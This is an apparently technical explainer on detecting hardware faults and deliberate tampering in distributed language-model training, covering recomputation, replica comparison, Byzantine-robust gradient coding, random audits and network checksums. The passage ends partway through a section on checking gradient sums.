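# Detecting corrupted training updates by recomputing them and comparing replicas

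## How a corrupted update enters training and what it can be compared with

Training a large language model adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The change from each step is called an update. A single chip lacks the memory and speed for this work, so developers spread each step over hundreds or thousands of accelerators (graphics processors, or GPUs, and similar chips such as Google's TPUs), sometimes in several data centers. The accelerators add their results together and apply the sum to every copy of the model, so one wrong result can change all the copies at once.

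A training update can be corrupted by accident or deliberately. Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error, which happens regularly in large production runs. Tampering is a deliberate change to an update by someone who controls a machine, a site or a network link.

Engineers look for both in four ways. They can repeat a computation on the same inputs, preferably on different hardware, and compare the results (recomputation). They can compare replicas, which are copies of the model that should hold identical values. They can use checksums, which are short values that represent a large block of numbers or a long message. Or they can set alarms on quantities that training software already logs, mainly the loss, which measures prediction error, and the gradient norm. How well each method works depends on where in the training step the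 corruption entered.

### The training step

*PyTorch Distributed* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a training step as three operations. The forward pass runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss. The backward pass then computes the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Finally, the optimizer step uses the gradient to change the weights. The gradient norm is the gradient's length as a vector.

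Data parallelism runs this procedure on several copies of the model at once. Each copy, called a data-parallel replica, takes a different share of the batch and computes a local gradient. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with eight GPUs and a model of about 128 million weights. The batch has 524,288 tokens (words or pieces of words), so each GPU processes 65,536 of them and produces a gradient of about 256 megabytes.

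An operation called all-reduce then adds the eight gradients and gives the result to all eight GPUs. A common version arranges the GPUs in a ring and cuts each gradient into eight chunks. In the first phase, reduce-scatter, the chunks travel around the ring and each GPU adds its own numbers to the partial sum it receives, until every GPU holds one finished chunk. In the second phase, all-gather, the finished chunks travel around the ring until every GPU has all of them.

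Every replica now applies the same optimizer step to its own copy of the weights. Many optimizers also store information from past steps. Adam, for example, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. The software periodically saves the weights and this optimizer state as a checkpoint, from which the run can restart after a failure.

Replicas stay identical because they start from the same state and receive the same summed gradient after every backward pass, as Li and colleagues point out. *Automatic Cross-Replica Sharding of Weight Update in Data-Parallel Training* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a compiler analysis that finds which operations give the same result on every replica. It starts with values that must be equal on all replicas: constants, the output of an all-reduce, and initial weights that the training framework (TensorFlow, for example) has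 marked as equal. It then goes through the program in order and marks an operation as redundant if all its inputs are redundant and it involves no randomness or side effects. Xu and colleagues wanted to save time by removing the repeated work, but their analysis also shows what replicas can usefully compare. This includes the summed gradient and the whole weight update, but not the local gradients, which come from different data.

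Equality between replicas is only part of correctness. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives two conditions that together make parallel training equivalent to training on one device. State consistency requires that devices hold bitwise identical values, apart from differences caused by the order of floating-point additions. Gradient integrity requires that every training sample enters the sum exactly once. Comparing weights tests only the first condition, so it misses a wrong gradient that a replica computes and sends as usual, because the weights stay consistent.

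In large models, one replica is a group of accelerators. Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator some of the layers, and tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a layer across accelerators. Each accelerator is therefore compared with the one at the same position in another replica. A wrong value also spreads inside its own replica before any gradient leaves that replica. When Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired faulty machines with healthy ones in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, they compared outputs before the accelerators within a machine exchanged data, because afterwards errors from one accelerator would have appeared on others.

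### Training across several sites

The most direct way to use several sites is to keep the same training step and run the all-reduce across them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how data parallelism could coordinate a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber. NVIDIA's software for training across several data centers organizes communication hierarchically, with a scaling efficiency of 96%. In a hierarchical sum, each site adds up its own gradients and sends only the subtotal, so the other sites don't receive the individual contributions.

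The alternative is to synchronize less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, in which each cluster (a "learner") has its own copy of the model and takes H ordinary steps on its own data in each round. The learner then sends a single update for the whole round, which is the difference between its weights at the start and at the end. The system averages these differences and treats the average as a gradient for a second, outer optimizer. If a chip makes an error early in the round, every later local step starts from wrong weights, and the other learners receive the accumulated result when the system averages the differences. Comparing learners during a round doesn't reveal the error, because healthy learners also differ from one another.

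In the decoupled version of the method, a central synchronizer merges the model piece by piece, without waiting for slow or broken learners, and sends each merged piece back. Because learners work at different speeds, two of them may never have identical weights across the whole model at the same time. They should all receive the same merged pieces, but this also means that any error the synchronizer makes in a piece goes to every learner.

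### Three places of corruption

An example with four replicas and a single weight can show where errors go. The weight starts at 10.0, and the optimizer subtracts 0.1 times the average gradient. The four local gradients are 2, 4, 3 and 3. Their sum is 12 and their average is 3, so every replica updates its weight to 9.7.

Suppose replica 3 computes 43 instead of 3. The all-reduce correctly adds 2, 4, 43 and 3 and returns 52 to every replica. The average is 13, so all four replicas update their weights to 8.7. The weights are identical bit for bit, but wrong. The table compares this case with errors that enter elsewhere.

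| Where the error enters | Sum that replicas 1 to 4 receive | Weights after the step | Comparison of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 9.7, 9.7, 9.7, 9.7 | Equal and right |
| Before the sum: replica 3's gradient is 43 | 52, 52, 52, 52 | 8.7, 8.7, 8.7, 8.7 | Equal and wrong |
| In the sum: a partial sum gains 40 | 52, 52, 52, 52 | 8.7, 8.7, 8.7, 8.7 | Equal and wrong |
| In transit: the finished sum changes between replicas 2 and 3 | 12, 12, 52, 52 | 9.7, 9.7, 8.7, 8.7 | Mismatch, two against two |
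| After the sum: replica 3 takes a wrong optimizer step | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 9.7, 9.7, 8.7, 9.7 | Mismatch, replica 3 stands out |

No comparison of weights can reveal corruption that occurs before the sum. Finding it requires computing the local gradient a second time from the same weights and data. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a "shadow" replica that repeats the work of one chosen replica at each step, so that the software can compare the two gradients at the all-reduce. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a report on GPU faults at ByteDance, describes a system that does something similar after an alarm. It divides the cluster into two halves, feeds both the same batch and compares hashes of the values that pass between pipeline stages. This requires deterministic training, in which healthy machines give bitwise equal results for equal inputs. GPUs do not do this by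 default, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms, which can vary between runs.

An error in the sum or in transit may or may not make the replicas' weights differ. If it occurs in a partial sum during reduce-scatter, all-gather distributes the same wrong total to every replica. An error in a finished chunk during all-gather reaches only the replicas further along the ring. In the example, two replicas then disagree with the other two, and a vote cannot settle which pair is right. Which replicas an error reaches also depends on the layout of the all-reduce. Avesani and colleagues also describe a tree, in which totals flow up to a root and back down, and a naive scheme, in which each GPU sends its full gradient to all the others. An error on the way down a tree reaches one branch. In the naive scheme, one damaged message corrupts one replica, because every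 GPU adds up the gradients for itself.

Comparing replicas works well for detecting corruption that occurs after the sum. Data-parallel replicas exchange gradients but never overwrite each other's weights, so under this simple optimizer the gap of 1.0 between replica 3 and the others remains, and a comparison many steps later will still find it. By then the error has also affected the other replicas, because replica 3 computes its next gradient from a weight of 8.7 and that gradient enters the next sum, where it has the same effect as corruption before the sum. Overwriting replica 3 with a neighbor's weights would make the copies equal again but would not undo its effect on the other three.

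A restart can also erase the difference between replicas that would reveal the corruption. Li and colleagues note that PyTorch's data-parallel module starts by broadcasting the model state from one process to all the others. If that state comes from replica 3, or from a checkpoint that replica 3 wrote, all four copies start with the same wrong value.

### How sharding removes the copies

Comparing replicas after the sum requires copies, which take up memory. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculate that training with Adam in mixed precision takes 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for the gradient and twelve for the optimizer state. Plain data parallelism stores all of this on every replica. Sharding divides it among N processes, so each stores and updates only 1/N. For a model with 7.5 billion weights on 64 GPUs, sharding the optimizer state reduces the memory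 per GPU from 120 GB to 31.4 GB. Sharding the gradients as well reduces it to 16.6 GB, and sharding the weights too reduces it to 1.9 GB.

Sharding changes the last row of the table above. Replica 3 is now the only owner of the weight. It receives the correct sum of 12 but takes a wrong optimizer step to 8.7, and the all-gather at the end of the step sends 8.7 to the other three replicas. All the copies agree, and no other replica has computed the same optimizer step, so comparing replicas now misses an error after the sum as well as one before it. If the software also shards the weights, the replicas do not keep full copies between uses.

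Large runs can shard within a group of machines and still replicate between groups. Xu and colleagues use partial sharding among subgroups of replicas for speed when there are many replicas. The reference page *multicluster training* describes a similar layout at Google, in which each superpod, a large block of tightly connected accelerators, hosts one replica, and data parallelism runs across superpods. If every site holds a full copy of the weights and optimizer state, the sites can still check each other's optimizer steps and stored weights, even when each site shards its copy internally. A mismatch between two sites shows only that one of them is wrong, but with three or more, a majority vote can identify a single faulty site.

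### Faulty chips and tamperers

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a hardware fault that made files disappear from a Facebook database. Engineers traced the loss to core 59 of one processor. The core returned 0 every time it computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, which is 156, but it correctly returned 142 for 1.1 to the power of 52. The machine's logs recorded no errors. Zheng and colleagues found that errors in 23 defective GPUs also depended on particular operations and input values. When they repeated the workloads that had raised alarms, the share of repetitions with a wrong result ranged from 0.000001% to 100% across the GPUs.

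Such a fault is hard to trigger, but it does not adapt to the check, and a second chip is unlikely to have the same one. Zheng and colleagues therefore base their diagnosis on the assumptions that at least one replica in the comparison is healthy and that defective groups do not all produce the same corrupted values. These assumptions fit what they saw in production, where GPU defects were rare and independent.

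Neither assumption is safe when a person is tampering deliberately. Dixit, Ma, Zheng and their colleagues all studied hardware faults, so the reason for treating tampering separately comes from the structure of the training step, not from their measurements. A tamperer on a network link can change gradients or merged weights as they travel between machines, but has no access to the machines' own computation or storage. The two ends of the link need a check that depends on a secret key, because a tamperer can replace an ordinary checksum with one that matches the changed message.

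A tamperer who controls a whole site can act at all three places there, and also controls any check that runs on the site's machines. Those machines can all give the same false answer, so agreement between them doesn't show that the answer is correct. The site can also keep correct model weights and pass every comparison with the other sites while sending a false gradient. In Decoupled DiLoCo, it could also raise its own influence. The synchronizer weights each learner by the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step, using counts that the learner reports. A site that reports twice the tokens for the same number of steps gets four times the raw weight.

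An auditor can check for false gradients by recomputing a random sample of updates on independent hardware, using the exact starting weights, data and settings. The site that produced the updates must commit to its results before it learns which ones will be checked. Otherwise, it could behave honestly only on those updates.

Alarms on loss and gradient norm depend only on how large an error's effect is, whatever its source. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that faults on one device could cause short spikes in both quantities, but also lasting divergence of the weights. On the real faulty machines that Ma and colleagues studied, weights drifted during pretraining while the loss curves stayed practically identical to those of healthy machines. Someone tampering with training can aim for that result by keeping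 each change small.

The table below covers each of the four families at each of the three places. Its entries assume a hardware fault. If someone who controls a site causes the corruption, an entry holds only when the check runs on hardware that person does not control.

| Check | Before the sum | In the sum or in transit | After the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Catches a wrong local gradient in any step it repeats | Catches it if the repeat includes every replica's contribution | Catches a wrong optimizer step, given the earlier weights and optimizer state |
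| Comparing replicas | Misses it, unless two replicas process the same data | Catches it only if replicas received different sums | Catches it where full copies exist; misses it where one owner updates a shard |
| Checksums | On arithmetic: can catch a wrong matrix product. On messages: miss it | On messages: catch changes in transit. A wrong addition needs a checksum on the sum itself | Catch stored weights that change; miss a wrong step whose result the software then checksums |
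| Loss and gradient-norm alarms | Catch only large effects | Catch only large effects | Catch only large effects, often some steps later |

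## Proofs about redundant gradients, majority votes and random audits

A wrong local gradient leaves every replica with the same weights, so finding it requires computing that gradient again. Theorists have worked out how many recomputations it takes to detect or correct errors, and how many errors randomly chosen recomputations will catch. Most of their proofs assume only that at most s machines return wrong results, which can take any value. The literature calls such machines Byzantine. The proofs therefore cover both hardware faults and tampering, except for those that assume the bad machines are randomly placed, which fits faults better.

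The proofs use a simpler setting than a modern language-model run. Workers compute gradients and send them to a parameter server, a central machine that adds them up and updates the model. The proofs assume this server works correctly, so they cover corruption before the sum but not errors in the sum or the optimizer step.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

In the earlier example with four replicas, replica 3 computed a gradient of 43 when the right answer was 3. Computing that gradient a second time can only reveal a mismatch, as when sites compare weights, and a majority vote needs a third result. If up to s machines can be wrong, s + 1 copies are enough to detect an error, because at least one copy is correct. Correcting the error by vote takes 2s + 1 copies, so that the correct ones are always in the majority.

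Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) prove in *DRACO* that if up to s workers may be faulty, no scheme can guarantee the exact sum of the gradients unless at least 2s + 1 workers compute each gradient. Suppose only two workers compute a gradient and one may be faulty. The server receives 3 from worker A and 43 from worker B. Either the gradient is 3 and B is faulty, or it is 43 and A is faulty. The messages are the same in both cases, so no decoding rule can return the right answer in both. When 2s workers compute a gradient, s faulty ones can produce the same tie. Having workers send combinations of several gradients doesn't help, because faulty workers can still send what they would have sent if the gradient had been different.

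Faulty workers must therefore be a minority of all workers. The proof also assumes that the server never computes a gradient itself. Later schemes drop this assumption and need fewer gradient copies as a result.

### How DRACO assigns and decodes gradients

DRACO has two schemes that reach the minimum of 2s + 1 copies. The simpler one, the repetition code, divides the workers into groups of 2s + 1. With 45 workers and s = 1, there are 15 groups of three. All workers in a group receive the same share of the batch, and each sends the sum of its gradients to the server. The server takes the majority result from each group and adds up the 15 results.

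The repetition code only works if the number of workers is a multiple of 2s + 1. The cyclic code avoids this restriction. It arranges the gradients in a circle and gives each worker 2s + 1 consecutive ones, with each worker starting one place after the previous worker. Every worker sends a single weighted sum of its gradients. For example, with four workers and four gradients, each worker computes three gradients, and the server can recover the sum of all four from any two messages. If one worker is faulty, the three pairs of messages that exclude it all give the correct sum.

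The decoder locates the faulty messages directly, because trying every subset would take too long with many workers. The weights come from a discrete Fourier transform matrix, which makes 2s combinations of the workers' messages equal zero when all messages are correct. Any nonzero result comes from faulty messages. To save time, the server first reduces each message to one number by multiplying it with a random vector. It then calculates the 2s combinations of these numbers and solves a system of s equations to find the faulty workers. It combines the remaining messages with weights that give the full sum. The decoder fails only if the random vector cancels an error exactly, which has probability zero.

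Chen and colleagues tested both codes by training small image and text classifiers on 45 Amazon cloud machines, of which one, three or five sent wrong gradients at each step. The simulated attacks were very crude. Each wrong gradient was either the true one multiplied by −100 or a vector with the same large negative number in every entry. Ordinary averaging could fail with a single bad machine. DRACO always converged, and it reached a given accuracy roughly 2 to 19 times faster than training with the geometric median, a kind of average that extreme values cannot shift far.

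The repetition code was faster than the geometric median because the geometric median is so slow to compute. On an image model called ResNet-152 with five bad machines, one step took about 254 seconds with the geometric median, 68 seconds with the repetition code and 30 seconds with ordinary averaging. Computing the gradients took 21 seconds with the repetition code, almost 13 times as long as the 1.6 seconds with ordinary averaging. The whole step took only 2.3 times as long because communication took most of the time on this cluster. The repetition code computes each gradient eleven times, so a run that spends most of its time computing would take nearly eleven times as long.

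### Voting in small groups

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) gives up exact recovery in order to use fewer copies of each gradient. The server randomly assigns workers to groups of r. The workers in each group compute the same gradients, and a majority vote decides the group's result, as in DRACO. The server then divides the winning results into larger sets, averages each set and applies a robust aggregator, such as the median, to the averages. This limits the influence of the few votes that faulty workers win.

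A vote goes wrong only if most of the group is faulty. With 45 workers, five of them faulty, and groups of three, this happens in 410 of the 14,190 possible groups, or 2.9%. On average, 0.43 of the 15 votes are wrong. Rajput and colleagues prove that the expected number of wrong votes falls exponentially as the group size r grows, while computation grows only in proportion to r. The precise theorem requires fewer than one worker in 40 to be faulty, although a separate bound covers groups of three. If r grows with the logarithm of the number of faulty workers, the final gradient is about as close to the true one as the ordinary randomness of batches allows.

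They also tested the method against a subtler attack than DRACO's, called "a little is enough". The faulty workers estimate the mean and spread of the correct gradients, then all send a value shifted from the mean by a limited amount. With 45 workers and five attackers, the median alone reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Adding votes in groups of three before the median raised accuracy to 86.2%.

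Random groups protect against an attacker only if the attacker cannot choose which machines to control. DETOX keeps its groups fixed for the whole run, so an attacker who learned the grouping could take over two workers in the same group of three and win its vote every time. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) assigns the work so that such an attacker gains little. It splits the batch into pieces and assigns them to workers using Latin squares, which are grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. Any two workers then share at most one piece, so with 15 workers, 25 pieces and three copies of each piece, two colluding workers can win the vote on at most one piece. The table gives the share of gradients that an attacker who knows the full assignment can corrupt.

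| Attackers among 15 workers | One copy | Three copies, fixed groups | Three copies, ByzShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% |

Fixed groups triple the computation but do no better than a single copy against this attacker, and often do worse. ByzShield is much better for two or three attackers but loses its advantage above five. For hardware faults, the average over random placements is a better guide than this worst case, because no attacker places defective chips in particular groups. A tamperer who controls a whole site is closer to the worst case. All the machines at the site count towards s, so the copies of each gradient need to be at different sites.

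### Finding and excluding the faulty workers

Excluding a faulty worker avoids the redundant computation needed to outvote it at every later step. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) presents Aspis, a method that identifies faulty workers from the pattern of disagreements. Every possible group of a fixed number of workers gets its own piece of the batch. With seven workers and groups of three, there are 35 pieces, and any two workers share five of them. The server then links two workers in a graph if they agree on every piece they share. Correct workers all agree, so they form a clique, a set in which every pair is linked. If the graph has a single largest clique, the server trusts its members and discards everyone else's results.

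Faulty workers that act independently and corrupt everything they compute are easy to find in this way, because they disagree with every correct worker. Colluding workers can avoid detection. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 are malicious and consistently disagree with workers 4, 5 and 6, but agree with worker 7. The graph then has two largest cliques, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and the server cannot determine which is correct, so it falls back on voting and the median. Even then, with 15 workers, three of them malicious, and groups of three, at most 10 of 455 pieces (2.2%) can be corrupt.

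Cutting every batch into 455 pieces requires very large batches. The Aspis+ variant uses far fewer pieces and reshuffles the assignment at each step, so a faulty worker is soon grouped with many different workers. In experiments, it found all the faulty workers within about five steps, but those workers were chosen at random and stayed the same for a while, which is more like a defective chip than a careful tamperer.

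Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, add copies only when needed. At first, s + 1 workers compute each gradient, which is enough to detect an error. If the copies disagree, s more workers compute the gradient, and a majority vote identifies the faulty workers. The server excludes them from the rest of the run. Each disagreement removes at least one faulty worker, so this can happen at most s times.

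The randomized version saves more computation. Most steps run with one copy of each gradient, and the server checks each step with probability f, choosing only after it receives the results. The expected share of computed gradients that the server uses is at least 1 − f × 2s/(2s + 1). With s = 5 and f = 1%, this bound is 99.1%. A worker that corrupts its gradient with probability p at each step escapes identification for t steps with probability at most (1 − fp)^t, which approaches zero as t grows.

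The server applies some wrong gradients before it catches the worker. Gupta and Vaidya argue that these do no lasting harm, because training converges to the same minimum from any starting point. That assumption is reasonable for simple models but doubtful for a large neural network trained for a fixed number of steps, because a corrupted gradient near the end of a run leaves few steps to correct it. Their optional rule for adjusting f is also poorly suited to detecting tampering, since it makes checks less frequent as the loss falls, which is usually late in training.

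### The chance that a random audit catches corruption

An audit applies the same idea to individual updates. Suppose an auditor recomputes each update with probability f on independent hardware, and k updates in the run are corrupted. The auditor misses any one of them with probability 1 − f. If the choices are independent, the auditor misses all k with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

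1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of updates recomputed | Chance of catching one corrupted update | Corrupted updates needed for a 50% chance | Corrupted updates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 10% | 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 5 |

The formula does not include the total number of updates, which matters only if the auditor draws a fixed number of updates and a large share of all updates are corrupt. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives both versions of the formula for dataset audits. If an auditor draws m of n items, the chance of finding at least one of k bad items is 1 − C(n − k, m)/C(n, m), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. With 100 items, 50 of them bad, drawing exactly one gives a 50% chance of finding a bad item. Selecting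 each item independently with probability 1% gives 39.5%, because sometimes the auditor selects nothing.

An experiment on training fits the formula reasonably well. In *SciCheck* (2026), a simulated forger skips part of a training run, and a verifier recomputes 10 randomly chosen segments. When the forger skips 30% of the segments, the formula predicts at most 3% of forged runs pass, and 2–4% did. When the forger skips 10%, the formula predicts 35%, and 31–49% passed. In the worst case, 22 of 45 forged runs passed, and in 21 of these the verifier had drawn no forged segment.

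Even a small audit catches a persistent fault quickly. At f = 1%, a chip that corrupts every update it computes has a 50% chance of being caught within 69 steps and a 95% chance within 299. Intermittent faults take longer to catch. A chip that corrupts one update in 1,000 needs about 299,000 steps to produce 299 corrupted updates and reach the same 95% chance. The error rates of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied at ByteDance varied by far more than a factor of 1,000, so the detection delay could be anything from a few steps to longer than the whole run.

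A tamperer who corrupts only one update has a 99% chance of escaping the same audit. Catching a single corrupted update with 95% probability requires recomputing 95% of all updates. Auditing later updates does not expose the corruption, because the auditor recomputes each update from the weights the worker actually had, so an honest update that starts from corrupted weights passes. The number k therefore counts only updates that introduce a new error, not later ones that inherit it.

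The chance of catching an attack also depends on whether the auditor samples whole steps or individual gradients. Suppose 100 machines all send false gradients in the same step. An auditor who selects 1% of steps and checks every machine in them has a 1% chance of catching the attack. Selecting 1% of individual gradients takes about the same amount of computation and raises the chance to 63%. A tamperer can lower it back to 1% by putting the whole change into one machine's gradient, but that makes the gradient larger and more likely to trigger a norm alarm.

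### If correct copies do not match exactly

Every vote and agreement graph described above compares results for exact equality, but GPUs often return slightly different values for the same computation. In DETOX, a group without a majority contributes zero, so three correct workers whose results all differed by rounding would lose their whole share of the batch. Gupta and Vaidya's server would treat such differences as a fault at every check. DRACO's cyclic code has a similar problem, since its combinations cancel to exactly zero only in exact arithmetic. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy made sure that correct workers in their experiments returned identical gradients, and suggested grouping similar values where this is not possible.

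Accepting small differences works for faults that cause large errors, but a tamperer can still make changes within the tolerance. The tamperer has less room than in the "a little is enough" attack, which relies on the variation among gradients from different data, because two copies of the same gradient should differ only by rounding.

### Choosing what to audit and who does it

The audit formula fails if the tamperer can predict which updates the auditor will check. In Karamuk and colleagues' protocol, the data holder first commits to every item by publishing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the item changes. A public randomness beacon then publishes a number that nobody could have predicted, and this number determines the sample, so no single auditor has to be trusted to choose it. The protocol works if at least one of the servers that record when the commitment arrived is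 honest and the beacon's colluding operators are too few to control it.

Repeated draws weaken the protection. If the data holder can make several commitments in secret and reveal only the one with the best draw, the audit has to catch every attempt. With 1,000 items, 10 of them bad, and a 10% sample, five attempts raise the chance of escaping detection from 35% to 88%. A training site that could blame a crash and resubmit a step would have the same advantage, so an audit has to count abandoned submissions as well as completed ones.

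Auditors can also be corrupt. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) describes a system in which participants train together by all-reduce, without a trusted server. After each step, they jointly generate random numbers to choose validators from among themselves. Each validator recomputes another participant's gradient instead of computing its own. If a share c of validators cover for the tamperer, the effective audit rate falls from f to f(1 − c). With f = 1% and a fifth of the validators corrupt, the chance of detection reaches 95% after 373 corrupted updates instead of 299. A corrupt validator can also accuse an honest participant, so someone has to repeat the computation before excluding anyone.

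### Reducing the number of copies

Computing every gradient 2s + 1 times takes too much computation for most large runs, even for s = 1. Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations*, reduce this to s + 1 times by letting the trusted server compute a few gradients itself. They explain the method as a game. Three players know the eight numbers in eight sealed envelopes, and two of the players may lie. A fourth player, who stands for the server, has to find the sum. He asks each of the others for the total and for the sum of the first half. If two players disagree on the total, they must also disagree on one of the halves, so he asks about half of that half, and continues until they disagree on a single number. Opening that envelope exposes at least one liar. After he has opened at most two envelopes, the remaining players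 agree on the correct sum.

In general, the server recomputes at most s gradients in a step. With s + u copies of each gradient, that maximum falls to s/u, rounded down. Hofmeister and colleagues prove that this is the best possible when workers are in fixed groups that compute the same gradients. The liars can always arrange for u workers to give one answer and s workers another, so that each recomputation exposes only u liars. The method needs only one correct worker in each group, not an honest majority.

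In *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations*, Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran (2025) extend the result to other assignments and to tasks where the server needs every individual answer. Overlapping assignments can slightly reduce the number of recomputations. With four malicious workers, five copies of each task and as many tasks as workers, a cyclic assignment needs three recomputations, while fixed groups need four.

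The table compares the cost of the main approaches for s = 5. A value of 1 means no repeated computation.

| Approach | Computations per gradient | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, as in DRACO | 11 | Exact sum at every step |
| Copies plus recomputation by a trusted server | 6, plus up to 5 single gradients on the server | Exact sum at every step |
| Random checks of 1% of steps, with added copies after a mismatch | 1.05 to 1.10 on average | Eventual exclusion of a worker that keeps sending wrong gradients |
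| Random audit of 1% of updates | 1.01 | 1% chance of catching any one corrupted update |

The game of coding framework needs neither an honest majority nor a trusted recomputation. The tutorial *Game of Coding* (2026) explains that the framework replaces the worst-case attacker with a rational one, who wants the result to be wrong but also wants the system to accept it. A large error makes rejection more likely, so the attacker has a reason to keep the error small, and the system can still obtain a useful estimate. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) extends the theory from single numbers to vectors, which is necessary for applying it to gradients. The approach also tolerates approximate results, as *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (2026) points out, so it does not require bitwise equality.

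The assumption about motives suits a marketplace where strangers earn money for computing gradients. It is much less suitable for a saboteur, who may be content to have results rejected and the run delayed, or for an attacker who needs only a small error. Most of the theory also concerns a single computation, while training is a long series of steps in which small accepted errors can add up.

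## Checksums for matrix products, network messages and gradient sums

Recomputing a gradient takes as much computation as the original calculation. Checksums take much less, because software can often work out what the checksum of a result should be without repeating the whole calculation. Networks already attach a checksum to every message, which protects gradients sent between machines. Similar checks on gradient sums and matrix products can reveal arithmetic errors.

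### Checks on links and packets

Most network links use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor using arithmetic without carries, and appends the remainder. To send 1101 with the divisor 1011, for example, it adds three zeros, divides 1101000 by 1011 and gets the remainder 001, so it transmits 1101001. The receiver divides all seven bits by 1011. A correct message leaves no remainder, but if the link flips the third bit, the remainder is 110 and the receiver discards the message. Ethernet uses a 32-bit remainder, so a randomly corrupted message has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of passing the check.

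Errors get past these checks far more often than that figure suggests. In TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, the sending machine adds a simple 16-bit sum to each packet and the receiving machine verifies it. By then, the links' CRCs should have removed nearly all damaged packets. Stone and Partridge (2000), in *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree*, recorded internet traffic and found that between 1 packet in 1,100 and 1 in 32,000 failed the TCP checksum. They identified nearly 100 patterns of error, caused by problems ranging from bad memory to software bugs. These errors happened inside machines, before the sender computed a CRC or after the receiver verified it. The rates come from the public internet of the 1990s and are a poor guide to a modern GPU cluster, but a CRC still protects data only while it crosses a link.

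An Ethernet switch recalculates the CRC of the packets it forwards, so a switch that damages a packet can send it on with a valid CRC. *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (2015) describes a case at Twitter in which a faulty switch and a kernel bug let corrupt data into a cache. The errors continued after engineers replaced the switch and stopped only when the engineers cleared the cache. InfiniBand, a common network in GPU clusters, adds a second CRC that switches pass on unchanged, so the receiver can detect damage done inside a switch.

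*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why better network links cannot guarantee that a file is copied correctly from one computer to another. The disk may return wrong data, the software may make a mistake while copying, the processor or memory may fail briefly, the network may damage a packet, or a computer may crash. A perfect network would prevent only the packet damage. The copying program can deal with all these threats by reading the finished copy back from the second disk, comparing its checksum with the original's, and trying again if they differ.

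The end-to-end argument is that only the programs at the two ends can fully check a transfer, so they need their own check however reliable the network is. Link checks are still useful because they save time. If a network loses 1 packet in 100, a file of 1,000 packets arrives complete only about once in 23,000 attempts, so resending single packets is faster than resending the whole file.

Saltzer and colleagues also describe a failure at MIT, where programmers relied on the network alone to catch corrupted data. The network used a checksum on every hop between gateways, but nothing protected the data while a gateway stored it. One gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. Over time it damaged many of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to check them by hand against old printed listings.

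### What link checks leave out

In an all-reduce, GPUs add to the data as they pass it along, and each GPU sends its partial sum as a new message with a new CRC. If a GPU adds incorrectly, the CRC is computed from the wrong sum, so the check still passes. Comparing what a GPU sent with the final sum doesn't catch the error either, because the two should differ even when every addition is correct.

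Link checks also miss corruption in host or GPU memory. Memory has its own error-correcting code (ECC), which can repair a flipped bit. However, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two language models, notes that ECC does not cover a GPU's arithmetic circuits or the registers between them. ECC also doesn't help if a faulty processor computes the wrong address and stores a correct value there. To catch this kind of error, Google's Spanner database regularly recalculates the checksums of data that stays in memory for a long time, as Bacon (2022) describes in *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System*. Training software could do the same for weights between optimizer steps.

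CRCs don't stop a tamperer either. In the example above, someone could replace 1101 with 1001 by sending 1001110, which also leaves no remainder. The usual defense is a message authentication code, which is computed with a secret key. The code should cover the sender's identity and the step number as well as the gradient, or the tamperer could resend an old gradient with its valid code. Saltzer and colleagues argue that the application has to check authenticity, since data is exposed again once it passes from the network into a machine.

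Spanner's engineers tried to keep data under a checksum at every stage, but Bacon notes that this is never fully possible, because many operations change the data so that its new checksum cannot be computed from the old one. Addition is an exception, so checksums can be used to check an all-reduce.

### Checking a gradient sum

Suppose three sites each compute a gradient with four entries and use the sum of the entries as a checksum. Adding the gradients first or the entries first gives the same result, so the checksum of the total gradient must equal the total of the three checksums. The table shows this check for a correct total and two wrong ones. The last column uses a weighted checksum, which multiplies the four entries by 2, 7, 1 and 4 before adding them.

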